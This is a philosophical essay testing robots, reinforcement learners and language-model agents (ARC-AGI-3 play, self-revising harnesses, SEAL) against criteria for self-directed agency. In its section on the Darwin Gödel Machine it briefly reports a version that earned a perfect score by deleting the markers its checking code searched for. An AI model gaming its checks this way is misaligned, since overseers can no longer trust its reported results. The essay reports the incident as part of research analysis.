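Stojanov, Trajkovski and Kulakov (2006), in *Interactivism in Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Intelligent Robotics*, turned Bickhard's theory into a list of what an artificial agent needs at a minimum:

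1. Some innate structure, which determines the actions it can start with.
2. An internal value system.
3. A mechanism that recognises patterns in the flow of its actions and sensations.
4. A way for these patterns to influence what it does.

The list rests on the idea that an agent partly creates its own inputs. In symbols, *S* = *f*(*A*, *E*), where *S* is what the agent senses, *A* is what it does, and *E* is the environment. A program that only receives data can't have representations in Bickhard's sense, however sophisticated its processing is.

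They then compare several existing machines with this model. Maja Mataric's robot Toto has a ring of 12 sonars and a compass. It looks for regions where its readings stay the same as long as it keeps doing the same thing, as they might while it drives along a corridor, and links these regions into a map. Jun Tani's robot Yamabico learns to predict its sensor readings with a recurrent neural network, which feeds its earlier activity back into itself. A later version has two levels. The lower one learns to recognise corridors, corners and crossings, and the upper one learns to tell rooms apart by the order in which these features occur.

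Both robots anticipate interactions, because what they expect to sense depends on where they are about to go. But they use these expectations to reach a given place, and Stojanov and his colleagues describe nothing in either robot that registers whether getting there was good for it. By contrast, in a system by Sunil Cherian and Wade Troxell, behaviours compete in a way that promotes the agent's survival as well as its tasks, but the designers wired the connections between the behaviours by hand. Stojanov and his colleagues object that, on Bickhard's theory, the agent should learn these connections itself.

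Tam-Tam, a program of about 400 lines, falls short of the criteria in a different way. A user taps a rhythm on one key, and the program predicts the next tap. It starts with a single steady beat. When its predictions fail, it stretches or compresses the intervals, and if that doesn't help, it adds, deletes or replaces notes and keeps the patterns that predict best. It therefore detects its own errors and changes because of them. But it forecasts the user's actions, and these forecasts don't depend on any action of its own, so they are like the pursuer's velocity rule and unlike an emulator.

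The three researchers also tested their own agent, Petitagé, which can move forwards, backwards, left and right in a simulated maze. It starts with an inborn sequence of moves and skips any move that a wall blocks. They ran it with the same inborn sequence in a maze of corridors and in a more open one. In the corridors, the sequences it performed averaged 19.6 moves, mostly forwards. In the more open maze, they averaged 26.9 moves and included many more turns. When the researchers plotted the sequences by similarity, those from the same maze tended to cluster.

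The researchers suggest that an agent could tell places apart by how its own actions turn out. The experiment shows that the environment leaves a pattern in what the agent does, but not that the agent recognises the pattern or acts on it. A ball rolling through the two mazes would also leave different tracks. The researchers had set aside Petitagé's navigation system, and they compared the sequences and drew the boundaries between the groups themselves. The plot also fits the data badly. Its "stress", a measure of distortion, is 0.38, and statisticians commonly treat 0.2 as poor.

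### Drescher's schema mechanism

Gary Drescher's program of 1991 comes closer to passing. It controls a simulated infant with a hand, a mouth and a movable field of view, and it stores what it learns in schemas with three parts:

context → action → result

A schema might be that if the hand is in front of the mouth and moves backwards, the mouth will feel a touch. At first the program has only a few schemas, with blank contexts and results. It fills these in by a statistical procedure called marginal attribution, which compares what follows an action in different contexts.

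Suppose, for example, that the mouth feels a touch after 10 of 100 backward movements of the hand, but in only 1 of 100 moments without such a movement. The movement seems to make a touch more likely, so the program creates a schema with the touch as its result. It then looks for a context that makes the result more reliable. If the hand was in front of the mouth before 10 of the 100 movements, and 9 of those led to a touch, adding this context raises the schema's reliability from 10% to 90%.

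*The Construction of Reality in an AI* (Johnston, 2023) describes how the program can build further on its schemas. Chaining joins schemas end to end, composite actions treat a series of steps as one, and synthetic items stand for conditions that the program can't sense directly. Johnston notes that the mechanism focuses on the first five sub-stages of the psychologist Jean Piaget's sensorimotor stage, which covers the first two years of a child's life.

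**Anticipation.** The program passes clearly. Each schema indicates what a particular action will bring about, and the result can prove it wrong.

The simulated infant mostly fails the criteria. It tracks how reliable its schemas are, but a false prediction is not in itself a bad outcome. It can also use its schemas to reach a goal, which gives it a standard of success in a limited sense, but a touch on the mouth neither feeds nor hurts it.

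The system meets the **modification** criterion at about the level of the bumblebee. The results of its earlier movements change how it later pursues a goal, and it acquires new actions, but the statistical procedure that makes these changes stays the same.

### CALM and the hidden lever

CALM, a later program described in Perotto (2013), *A Computational Constructivist Model as an Anticipatory Learning Mechanism*, addresses evaluation more directly. It too learns from schemas made up of a context, an action and an expectation. Each element of a schema can be true, false or undefined, and the schemas form a tree that runs from general situations to specific ones. When an expectation fails, the program looks for a difference in the context that would explain the failure, and splits the schema in two. If the sensors provide no such difference, it adds an element that stands for a property it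 can't sense. It weakens the expectation only if that also fails.

Perotto and his colleagues tried CALM on the flip problem, which one can picture as a lever that the agent can't see, set to either left or right. The agent can push left, push right or wait, and a light flashes only when the lever moves. At first, pushing left seems to produce a flash at random. Remembering the last few moves isn't enough, because the agent may have waited any number of times since it last pushed. CALM solves the puzzle by adding a hidden element to its schemas, which in effect represents where the lever is. It can then predict every flash.

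The bee's update rule couldn't do this, because it works with a fixed set of features, while CALM can add one that none of its sensors detects. The puzzle partly resembles Hooker's open problems, since the agent starts without a category it needs for the solution. CALM therefore meets the anticipation criterion and more than meets the modification criterion, although its procedure for splitting schemas doesn't change. One small puzzle doesn't show how far the method extends. Perotto wrote that no existing system had both convincingly implemented constructivist principles and dealt with complex environments, and he presented CALM as a step towards one that could.

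Perotto's design handles evaluation by dividing the agent into a mind and a simulated body that sends the mind evaluative signals. *Anticipatory?*, a commentary published in response, objects that these signals amount to low-level physiological drives and can't account for more sophisticated motives such as curiosity. This objection has little force under Hooker's second criterion, though it would be a good one against a theory of human children. Hunger is a low-level drive too, and Hooker's bumblebee meets the criterion without being able to extend its norms. It is harder to say whether signals from a *simulated* body can count, and the same question arises for much of reinforcement learning.

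### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can improve its behaviour by interacting with its environment. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, compares the problem to that of a plover chick that has to learn how to survive by hopping around. Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021), in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, describe the agent's response rule, called its policy, as one that maximises the reward it can expect in future. In a common version, the agent stores an estimated value *Q* for each action in each situation, and updates it after acting:

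*Q* ← *Q* + *α*(*r* + *γV*′ − *Q*)

Here *r* is the reward received, *α* is the learning rate, *V*′ is the estimated value of the best action in the next situation, and *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If *V*′ is zero, this is the bumblebee's update rule. The extra term lets an action gain value by leading to a place where rewards are available, even if the action brings no reward itself.

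A system that learns in this way meets the third criterion as long as it keeps learning. Engineers often train a robot in simulation and switch off its learning before they release it. The released robot can be very skilful, but if its policy is fixed, it is a merely directed system with a well-chosen response rule. One can test for this by changing something after the robot's release, such as the grip of the floor, and seeing whether it improves with practice. A robot with a fixed policy might also adapt by using a memory within that policy, so if the robot improves, the blocking test is needed as well.

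Whether a reinforcement learner anticipates depends on its design. Suppose a robot can go left, to a room with a charger worth 10, or right, to one with a weaker charger worth 4. With *γ* at 0.9, it learns that going left is worth 9 and going right 3.6. Someone then places it in the left room, where it finds that the charger has stopped working, and carries it back to the start. A "model-free" learner has only its stored values and updates the value of going left only by going left, so that value is still 9 and the robot will drive to the broken charger. A "model-based" learner also stores where each action leads, so it can work out that going left is now worth nothing, and it will turn right on its next trip.

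This is outcome devaluation with a robot in place of the rat. The model-free learner behaves like a rat with a habit, and it stores something closer to the strength of an attraction than to an expectation about the charger. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes that the essential property of an agent is the ability to model what would result from its possible actions. The model-free learner would also fail this definition, but Drescher's program and the model-based robot meet it. The definition does not require a system to sustain itself.

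### Butlin's argument, and who sets the reward

Machine-learning researchers routinely call reinforcement learners "agents" but don't use the word for systems trained by supervised learning, which learn from examples labelled with the right answers. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that this distinction is right. Both kinds of system learn to produce outputs selectively in response to inputs, which is enough for agency by the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria. But only reinforcement learning is sensitive to an output's instrumental value, meaning what the output leads to. It produces systems that use the effects of their outputs on later inputs to do well over a whole episode of interaction.

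An image classifier's label for a photograph doesn't affect which photograph it receives next, but a chess program may sacrifice its queen because of the position this will produce five moves later. One of the comparisons by Stojanov and his colleagues gives this distinction some experimental support. Domenico Parisi and Federico Cecconi found that neural networks learned hidden properties of an environment better when they could act, and so partly control their own input, than when they received it passively.

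Butlin's argument about agency applies to chess programs that have finished training as well as those still learning, but self-direction requires more than agency. The argument does support the claim that such programs have goals, though critics can reply that the goals belong to whoever wrote the reward. If a designer rewards a chess program for losing, for example, training will produce one that is good at losing.

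A reward chosen by designers can't by itself disqualify a reinforcement learner from being self-directed, since natural selection gave cheetahs hunger and it still guides them. It matters more whether the system can still evaluate the results of its actions without its trainers. A bee tastes nectar with her own body, so she can still taste it in a meadow that no experimenter has visited. In a typical chess program, separate training software works out who won and adjusts the program accordingly. Without that software, the program can still play, but winning or losing no longer changes anything in it.

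Some reinforcement learners pass this test without outside scoring. Johnston describes work from 2004 by Andrew Barto and colleagues, whose agents use surprise as a reward. They repeat an action as long as its effects are surprising and stop once they can predict them. A system by Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues records its prediction errors in different regions of its experience and uses this record to choose what to do next. In both cases the reward depends on the agent's own errors, which nobody outside needs to measure. A designer still wrote the formula, but this doesn't matter on the functional reading, which accepts any standard that works inside the system.

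On the strict reading, a standard counts only if it arises from the system's work of keeping itself in existence. Curiosity of this kind fails that test, as chess does, because an agent that never satisfied its curiosity would run just as long. A reward could pass only if it depended on the learner's own upkeep.

### Rewards that depend on a need

In 2014 Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a theory called homeostatic reinforcement learning, in which the reward for an outcome is the amount by which it brings the body closer to an internal set point. Let *h* be the level of some reserve, such as energy, and let the set point be 10. If one measures the distance from the set point by its square, then:

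distance = (10 − *h*)²

reward = distance before − distance after

Suppose a piece of food adds 2 units. At level 6, the distance falls from 16 to 4, so the food earns a reward of 12. At other levels the same food is worth more or less:

| Level before eating | Distance before | Distance after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 6 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
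| 10 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

At level 9, the food takes the agent from 1 unit below the set point to 1 unit above it, so the agent is no better off, and eating makes a full agent worse off.

The formula also gives the agent no incentive to starve itself so that it can be rewarded for eating. Falling from level 10 to level 6 reduces its reward by 16, and the two meals that restore the level add 12 + 4 = 16. These cancel out before discounting, and the agent ends up with a net loss because later rewards count for less. If a designer instead gave a reward of 12 for each meal eaten at level 6, the agent could gain reward by repeatedly starving itself down to that level.

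With more than one reserve, the agent has something like a small norm matrix. Suppose its water also has a set point of 10, a drink adds 2 units, and the two distances add together. At food level 6 and water level 4, a drink gives a reward of 20 and a meal only 12, so drinking comes first. If water is at 8 instead, a drink gives only 4, so the meal comes first. The agent's priorities shift with its condition, which the fixed layers of Brooks's robots did not allow. But the set points stay where the designer put them, so the agent, unlike the cheetah cub, can't acquire a norm of its own.

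A homeostatic learner is also easy to test for evaluation. With a rat, experimenters can lower the value of food by making the animal ill or letting it eat its fill beforehand. With the learner, they can raise the stored level to 10 and see whether it immediately stops working for food. If it does, its action depends on the food's current value to it. If it stops only after eating and being worse off for it, it has formed a habit. A homeostatic learner that passes this test, models the results of its actions and keeps learning has all three capacities in a simple form, at least on the functional reading.

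### Is a simulated need a need?

In most programs of this kind, *h* is only a number. When it reaches zero, the software may end the trial and start another, but neither the computer nor the program is damaged. A strict reader will say that the program only models a need, as a weather forecaster's computer models rain. The same applies to the simulated cell that steers by its metabolism, which shows how a need can guide behaviour but does not itself need anything.

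A programmer could make the program's survival depend on how it behaves by having the computer delete it when *h* reaches zero. But the programmer would have added that threat, and collecting simulated food would only avert it. The power supply and the people who maintain the hardware would still be what keeps the program running. Similarly, a prisoner whose captors will shoot her unless she solves a crossword has a strong reason to solve it, but crosswords aren't part of how her body sustains itself.

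A battery is a more serious candidate, because a robot stops when its battery runs out. Many robot vacuum cleaners return to a charging dock when their charge is low. They switch activities in response to an internal signal, and the switch helps keep them running. Bickhard's candle flame cannot switch activities in this way.

Robot vacuum cleaners, unlike animals, can run out of energy without lasting damage. One with a flat battery can stand in a cupboard for a month and will work again once someone charges it, but a cheetah that goes without food for that long dies and can't be revived. The robot's body, like a rock, stays intact without energy, so the robot needs energy only to *operate*, whereas the cheetah needs it to go on existing. The robot's charge signal is therefore tied to a real condition of its activity, but not to the kind of self-maintenance that Hooker means.

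| What runs low | What happens at zero | Strict reading | Functional reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number in a simulation | The trial ends | Not a need | Counts if it guides what the agent does |
| A robot's battery | The robot stops but stays intact | At most a need for operating | Counts if it guides what the robot does |
| A cheetah's blood sugar | The cheetah dies and its body decays | A need | Counts |

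Some researchers hope that a machine that had to keep its own internal conditions within limits might develop something like genuine concern for itself. Others define agency in AI systems without mentioning upkeep. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, argue that the usual definitions in terms of autonomy and goal-directedness haven't kept up with the spread of AI agents. They propose three criteria: action grounded in beliefs and desires, action that is coherent given a model of the world, and action that one can explain by tracing its causes. A program with a purely simulated need could in principle satisfy all three. The criteria also don't require a system to revise its way of acting, so Wilson and colleagues could call a system an agent when Hooker would call it merely directed.

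The strict reading has its own difficulty with outside help. A patient in intensive care may depend on machines for breathing and food, but her pain is still her own. A strict reader can answer that her cells still rebuild themselves. But Hooker allows that some firms are autonomous, and a firm keeps itself going largely by paying people to do the work. A delivery robot could earn money and spend it on electricity, spare parts and a mechanic. If paying for repairs counts as self-maintenance in a firm, it is hard to see why it shouldn't count in the robot.

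Hooker's possible answer is that autonomous systems are nested, with cells as the autonomous components of animals and humans as the autonomous components of firms. The delivery robot has no such components, since its motors and circuits don't maintain themselves. But a cell has none either, because its molecules aren't alive, so autonomy can't generally require them. A cell can make its own parts, but a firm that buys its machines and hires its staff lacks that ability almost as completely as the robot does.

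## Language-model agents judged by the criteria

A language model is a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict how a text continues. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) and adding it to the text. On its own it can only produce text. Engineers turn it into an agent by adding a program, called a harness, that passes it observations, carries out the commands it writes, and returns the results. Such agents now write software, manage calendars and play video games. Their boundaries are harder to identify than those of a cheetah or a robot vacuum cleaner, and whether they count as self-directed depends on where we draw those boundaries.

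### Weights, session or whole system

There are three candidates for the thing we judge:

- **The trained weights** are the numbers that fix how the network responds to any text. GPT-3, a model from 2020, had 175 billion of them.
- **A session** is one run of the model on a growing text, which contains the user's request, the model's reasoning and commands, and the results of those commands.
- **The whole system** is the model together with its harness, its tools, and any files that later sessions can read. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, write it as *S* = (*M*, *H*), where *M* is the model and *H* is the harness, and treat this pair as the thing whose abilities one measures.

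Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) point out in *Transforming Agency* that once a language model is trained, processing a text leaves no interaction history in its weights, though the system feeds the model's own output back to it. They compare the model to Leonard Shelby, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

| What one judges | Where it keeps its interaction history | What its experience can change |
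|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Nowhere | Nothing |
| A session | In the text so far | What it does until the session ends |
| Model, harness and files | In the text, notes and code | What it does in later sessions too |

People may disagree about whether a language model learns from its mistakes only because some mean the weights and others mean a session. The weights alone can't meet Hooker's third criterion, and a session is the smallest candidate that might.

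### Why training is outside modification

In the main phase of training, a program gives the network the beginning of a passage and compares its prediction with the word that comes next. In Barandiaran and Almendros's example, the passage begins "Elephants don't play" and the next word is "chess", but an untrained network might predict "purple". The program calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts all of them slightly. Developers then train the model further, for example by rewarding answers that people rated highly or solutions that were correct.

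This is outside modification in Christensen and Hooker's sense, because a separate program, rather than the model, holds the right answer, computes the error and alters the weights. Developers decide when that program runs. The model that people use does not include it, so failing at a task does not change the model's weights.

Reinforcement learning lets a model act and changes it according to the outcome, much as a bee's visits to flowers change the bee. If we count the model and its training program as one system, that system does revise itself. But it depends on engineers to choose the tasks and rewards, and its ability to revise itself doesn't help the model after release.

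Training comes from outside the model, but that doesn't disqualify what it produces, just as an outside origin doesn't disqualify the cheetah's hunger. Training could give a model the ability to correct itself within a session, and we have to look at sessions to find out whether it has.

### Planning in games without instructions

Predicting text differs from anticipating an interaction. When a language model continues a story, it predicts words, and nothing happens afterward that could prove it wrong. When the model runs as an agent, the text that follows includes the results of its own commands, so it can anticipate what its actions will do.

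ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of games that test this well. Each game uses a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells, and on each turn the player presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the objects are, what the keys do, or how to win. Each game has at least six levels. Random moves sometimes solve the first, but the designers checked that a million steps of random play would not solve the later ones. Players earn credit for each level they complete, but less if they needed more actions than people did, and later levels count for more.

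When the games came out in March 2026, people could solve all of them, but the best AI model scored 0.50%. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own way of managing the model's memory.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which the model noted which cells controlled which parts of a mechanism, then wrote down a sequence of moves to extend one part, retract another, and shorten the first again. In a maze with guards, the model used a different harness that let it run code. It wrote separate programs to find its way, handle combat, model the moving patrols, and check its predictions against what it observed.

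This meets the first criterion. Like an emulator, the agent's model of the game gives different forecasts for different actions, and the agent can detect when a forecast is false. The agent can also rehearse moves by searching through them in its own program before it makes any. In the runs with OpenAI's memory management, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is further evidence, because trial and error would have taken many more actions. Familiarity with similar games could also save actions, but the designers required every game to be unlike existing ones.

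An agent's written plan may not drive its behaviour, since a model's stated reasoning can differ from whatever produced its actions. This is unusually easy to test in language-model agents, because an experimenter can change one number in the agent's notes and see whether its next moves follow the altered plan.

Results from longer games add some support. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, finished the role-playing game *Pokémon FireRed*. The model could have learned much of the route from walkthroughs in its training text. It also completed a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, and walkthroughs are less likely to explain that result because the card game came out after the model's training data ends.

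Success over many steps also says something about error correction. Barandiaran and Almendros worry that an agent following a recipe with 98% accuracy could still end up putting a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If each of 50 steps has a 98% chance of going right and one uncorrected mistake ruins the cake, then:

chance of success = 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

If the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only 0.2% of steps leave an uncorrected mistake, and its chance of completing a 50-step task rises to 0.998⁵⁰, or about 90%. An agent that regularly completes long tasks must therefore either make extremely few mistakes or repair most of them.

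### Who sets the standard

According to Barandiaran and Almendros, a language model's standards come from its training, which uses a loss function (a formula that measures the model's errors) that is "completely extrinsic" to the model's own operations. In a session, the standard usually comes from the user, who asks the agent to fix a bug or book a flight.

Suppose an agent rewrites a faulty program and runs a test, which fails. The error message enters the session, and the agent changes its approach because of it. This satisfies the functional reading of the second criterion, which requires only that the outcome affect something inside the system and that this affect what the system does next. A person can have written the test, as long as the agent runs it and uses the result.

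The agent fails on the strict reading. Its standards don't arise from work it does to keep itself in existence, because it does no such work. If it stopped fixing bugs, it would still have power until somebody decided to switch it off. A company may well withdraw an agent that performs badly, but that threat comes from outside the agent, like the deletion of a simulated creature whose energy has run out.

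Fenoglio's *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) gives a different reason for placing the standard of correctness outside the model. On this view, only the humans who receive a model's output enforce that standard, and only humans answer for the consequences. Making a commitment requires taking part in a practice where others can challenge what a speaker says and hold the speaker to it. More capable models wouldn't change this, since the requirement concerns a system's position among others, not its behaviour.

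This seems a reasonable account of why a company can't blame its chatbot for a false promise, but it is too strict as a test of evaluation in Hooker's sense. Nobody holds a bumblebee to commitments, and it can't give reasons for leaving an empty flower, yet it uses its own measure of nectar to decide where to go next.

### Do models notice their own mistakes?

Barandiaran and Almendros support their verdict with the testable claim that models can often identify an error when asked to look for one, but "never 'realize' their mistake unless prompted to do so". They attribute this to the models being autoregressive, meaning that each new token depends on the text so far.

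The claim fairly described many chatbots in 2023, but it is no longer true of models trained to reason at length. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported on a model that it had rewarded mainly for correct final answers. During training, the model began to stop partway through a mathematical problem and re-examine an earlier step, although nobody had given it examples of doing so. The autoregressive loop helps because a wrong step becomes part of the text the model reads next, so the model can react to it.

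Astra's program for comparing predictions with observations is a more deliberate case. Lehmann and Vahdati report a study in which models rewrote their own harnesses with no human guidance between stages. In 18 of 54 revisions, a result that came in after an edit led the model to edit again, undo the change, alter its tests or stop.

In these cases, no one told the agent that it had made a mistake. It had to work that out, and this is the difference that matters. Barandiaran and Almendros could answer that the harness prompts the model every time it returns a result, but in that sense hunger also prompts a cheetah.

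Their claim still points to a real weakness in how agents judge their own revisions. The models in Lehmann and Vahdati's study could keep an old harness if they judged it better, but they never did. Every revision added or removed at least 84 lines of code, and 12 of the 27 final harnesses scored lower than the originals on games the models hadn't learned from. A simple rule that picked whichever version had done best on the practice games would have kept the original in nine cases and reduced the number of lower-scoring harnesses from 12 to five. The comparison somewhat favors the rule, because the models had to submit their last revision before it was scored. Even so, they identified faults in particular moves or pieces of code far more reliably than they recognized that a whole new approach was no improvement.

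A model's answer when asked whether it has detected an error is weaker evidence than its behavior. Fenoglio describes experiments by Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a model and tested whether the model could report it. Models sometimes could, but unreliably and only in some contexts.

### Learning within a session

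A model's weights stay the same during a session, yet it may play the tenth level of a game much better than it could have without the first nine. This can be described as a fixed rule with a changing memory, but that description fits any learner. The useful test is therefore to block the agent's record of past outcomes and see what abilities it loses.

The two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 come close to such a test, although nobody designed them for that purpose. According to OpenAI, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes. Once the text exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. A grid has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the model could see at most about 42 past grids. In Hooker's terms, the harness set how far back the agent's interactive time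 window reached, except for what the notes preserved.

OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning, and instead of deleting old messages it used compaction, which summarises a conversation when it grows too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output.

ARC Prize later ran Astra on games that developers could not see in advance, with its standard harness and with one that used OpenAI's settings. It also varied how much reasoning the model did:

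| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with OpenAI's settings and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. More reasoning usually helped a great deal with the standard harness but made almost no difference with OpenAI's settings. This is likely because the model used much of its reasoning under the standard harness to recover what it had already worked out. Retained history therefore seems to matter more in these games than how long the model thinks about each move.

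TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as much of the press did, because Sol's figure comes from the standard harness. Astra's comparable figure is 62.7%.

The gap doesn't clearly show self-correction, though. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped improving and also got worse at the immediate task, because it had to interpret the game afresh on every turn. Losing its methylating enzymes impairs *E. coli* in a similar way, even though the bacterium follows only a fixed rule. A better experiment would let an agent keep its conclusions about the current state of the game and remove only the record of which attempts had failed. If the agent then repeated failed approaches but otherwise played normally, it must have been using its failures to change its method before the record was removed.

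Even without that experiment, language-model agents seem to meet the third criterion within a session. An agent that starts with a program for navigating a maze, encounters patrols, and writes a new program to deal with them has changed how it acts because of what happened to it. This more than meets the standards applied to the bumblebee.

### Notes that outlast the session

Some agents can write to files that later sessions read. Suppose an agent breaks a website by changing its code without running the tests, and then writes "always run the tests first" in its notes. If the next session runs the tests because of the note, a failure has led the whole system to change how it acts, even though the session that made the mistake is over.

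An experimenter has to check who wrote the note. If the user added it after a customer complained, the change came from outside the agent. The experimenter also has to check that the note has an effect, by deleting it and seeing whether the old behaviour returns. To test whether the agent's evaluation of its own work adds anything, the experimenter could give some agents notes from their own past tasks and others the same number of notes from unrelated tasks.

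Whether a text file counts as part of the model depends much more on what the file does in the system than on where it is stored. Similarly, a person with severe memory loss who relies on a diary still corrects her own mistakes, provided she writes the entries and acts on them.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a coding agent that modifies its own harness. In each round, a fixed outer program picks a version of the agent from an archive. That version studies records of its performance, then proposes and makes a change to its own code. The outer program tests the new version on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it still works. The language model's weights never change. After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of a set of real software problems, up from 20% at the start.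 On a second set, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

This process resembles evolution as much as learning. A version that fails produces a descendant that may do better, rather than improving itself, and a program outside it decides which versions to copy and which problems to test them on. The machine revises itself when judged as a whole archive, although each version is mostly modified from outside and the designers fixed both the standard and the rule for choosing parents. In a side experiment meant to stop agents from inventing the results of tools they hadn't run, one version earned a perfect score without doing what the designers wanted, by removing the markers that the checking code searched for.

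Lehmann and Vahdati tested more directly whether models get better by revising themselves. Each model built a harness for ARC-AGI-3 from a minimal starting point, played five practice games with it, and rewrote it twice using its own records and scores. The researchers then tested all three versions on twenty other games. They ran the whole procedure 27 times, three times for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort.

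Scores on the five practice games rose by 8.42 points on average. Scores on the other games rose by only 2.80, with a 95% interval from −1.44 to 7.35, so the average benefit there could be zero. Much of what the models learned evidently helped little outside the practice games.

Individual results varied widely. After one revision changed how a harness handled memory, observations and its action budget, its score rose from 29.24 to 53.56. In another run, the model replaced a connected chain of responses with separate calls and a short memory. This made play much cheaper, but the score fell from 43.95 to 21.99. The drop fits the comparison between the official harnesses, although the model changed other things too, and scores vary by several points even when the same harness replays the same games.

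Harnesses that people helped to design do far better. With Anthropic's model Opus 5, one of them scored 100 on every public game, while the models' own final harnesses averaged 39.95 on twenty of those games at the same reasoning setting. The conditions differed, however, because the designers of the higher-scoring harness had used all the public games to choose among its strategies. Lehmann and Vahdati describe outside modification well when they argue that, if a human has to redesign an agent for each new task, what improves is "the engineer's understanding, transferred into the system by hand".

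Other recent work also shows that producing revisions is easier than choosing good ones. Lehmann and Vahdati cite a system that completed 39 of 40 planned updates to its harness while its success on test problems fell by 14.5 percentage points. They also cite one that improved over 20 to 40 rounds, with gains that carried over to new problems. This second system had explicit rules for rejecting changes that didn't clearly help, but its designers supplied them, so the agent still lacked its own judgement about when to leave itself unchanged.

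### Agents that retrain themselves

SEAL, a 2025 system by Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, changes the weights of its language model. The model reads a passage and writes study material about it, such as a list of the passage's implications. An ordinary training program then adjusts the weights to fit this material. The researchers had earlier used reinforcement learning to reward the model for writing material that led to better answers after the adjustment. Answering questions without seeing the passages, the model got 33.5% right after training on the passages alone and 47.0% right after training on its own material as well.

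The third criterion asks for change in the light of the system's own evaluation, and SEAL has little of that, even though it changes the model's weights, which normally stay fixed after training. The researchers' questions determined which study material was good. Once that phase is over, the model writes material and absorbs it without testing whether it helped. Its performance on earlier passages also tended to decline as it absorbed new ones, and the procedure had no step for detecting this and returning to them. An agent that writes itself a useful note after a failure satisfies the criterion better, even though its weights don't change.

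### How open are the problems?

ARC-AGI-3 probably comes closer to Hooker's open problems than any other widely used test. The player has to find out what the objects are, which of them matter, and what would count as winning. Hooker remarked in 2009 that artificial intelligence had made no significant progress on open problems, but Astra's success makes that look out of date.

Still, each game's goal exists before anyone plays it, and the player has to discover it. The harness also shows the model which level it has reached. When that number goes up, something the agent did was right, even if it has not yet identified what. The agent is like the cheetah cub, which can tell from its hunger whether a hunt has succeeded but not why. Someone planning a good party has no such number. The games also don't show what an agent would do if its first idea of success were mistaken and nothing in its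 surroundings corrected it.

Astra's play has some of the marks of self-directed anticipative learning. In the maze, it added combat and then patrols to its categories, and changed its methods as it did so. Later levels combine elements of earlier ones, so a player has to build on its discoveries. It is unclear whether Astra also gets better at *learning* new games. An experimenter could let it carry its notes from one game to the next and compare it with a copy that starts each game without them. If the copy with notes needed fewer actions with each unrelated game to work out the rules, it would have learned something about how to explore.

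ARC Prize says that the games have fixed, closed-ended rules and goals, unlike most of the world, and it doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. Astra is also harder to compare with the human players when it can write and run programs, because they had no such tools.

### Does competence refute the negative verdict?

None of this would persuade Barandiaran and Almendros that language models are agents, because they apply the 2009 definition of agency. They reach a separate verdict on each of its three conditions:

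- **Individuality.** The model doesn't produce or maintain itself. It is even hard to say what the individual would be, since the hardware works in the same way whatever the model is processing.
- **Normativity.** Nothing the model does puts its existence at risk, and others set its goals.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** The model mostly reacts to prompts. Here they allow that memory, tools and planning can make it more of a source of its own actions, though not enough to make it a genuine agent.

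They call such a model an "interlocutor automaton", or a library that talks. It can carry out tasks that have the structure of purposeful action, because people's purposes shaped its training text, but the purposes are not its own. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran, 2026) maintains this verdict for systems that search the web, take notes and remember their users. *Large Models of What?* (Birhane and McGann, 2024) similarly argues that human speech requires a body, participation with others and something at stake, and that language models have none of these.

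The first two verdicts are sound, given the definition. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't bring a model closer to maintaining itself. The third verdict has become harder to defend for whole systems as agents work longer between human instructions. The paper's argument that the model has no internal state applies to the weights, but less well to a system that preserves its reasoning and plans from one move to the next.

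The essay *Sense-Making Reconsidered* argues that the competence of language models is a reason to reconsider embodied theories. These theories have long held that using language skilfully requires sense-making, the meaningful perspective that a living being has on its world. Language models now use language skilfully, so either they are sense-makers without living bodies or this skill doesn't require sense-making. The essay favours the first answer because the second would weaken the claim that human thinking is bound up with lived experience. It proposes that theorists work out which features of sense-making are universal and which belong only to organisms.

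The second answer seems easier to accept than the essay suggests. People may need lived experience to learn a language even if a machine can get similar results from billions of sentences that living people wrote. Birhane and McGann compare language models with an airliner, which tells us little about how hummingbirds fly. The comparison is a good one, but it is awkward for them because an airliner does fly, even though it flies differently from a hummingbird.

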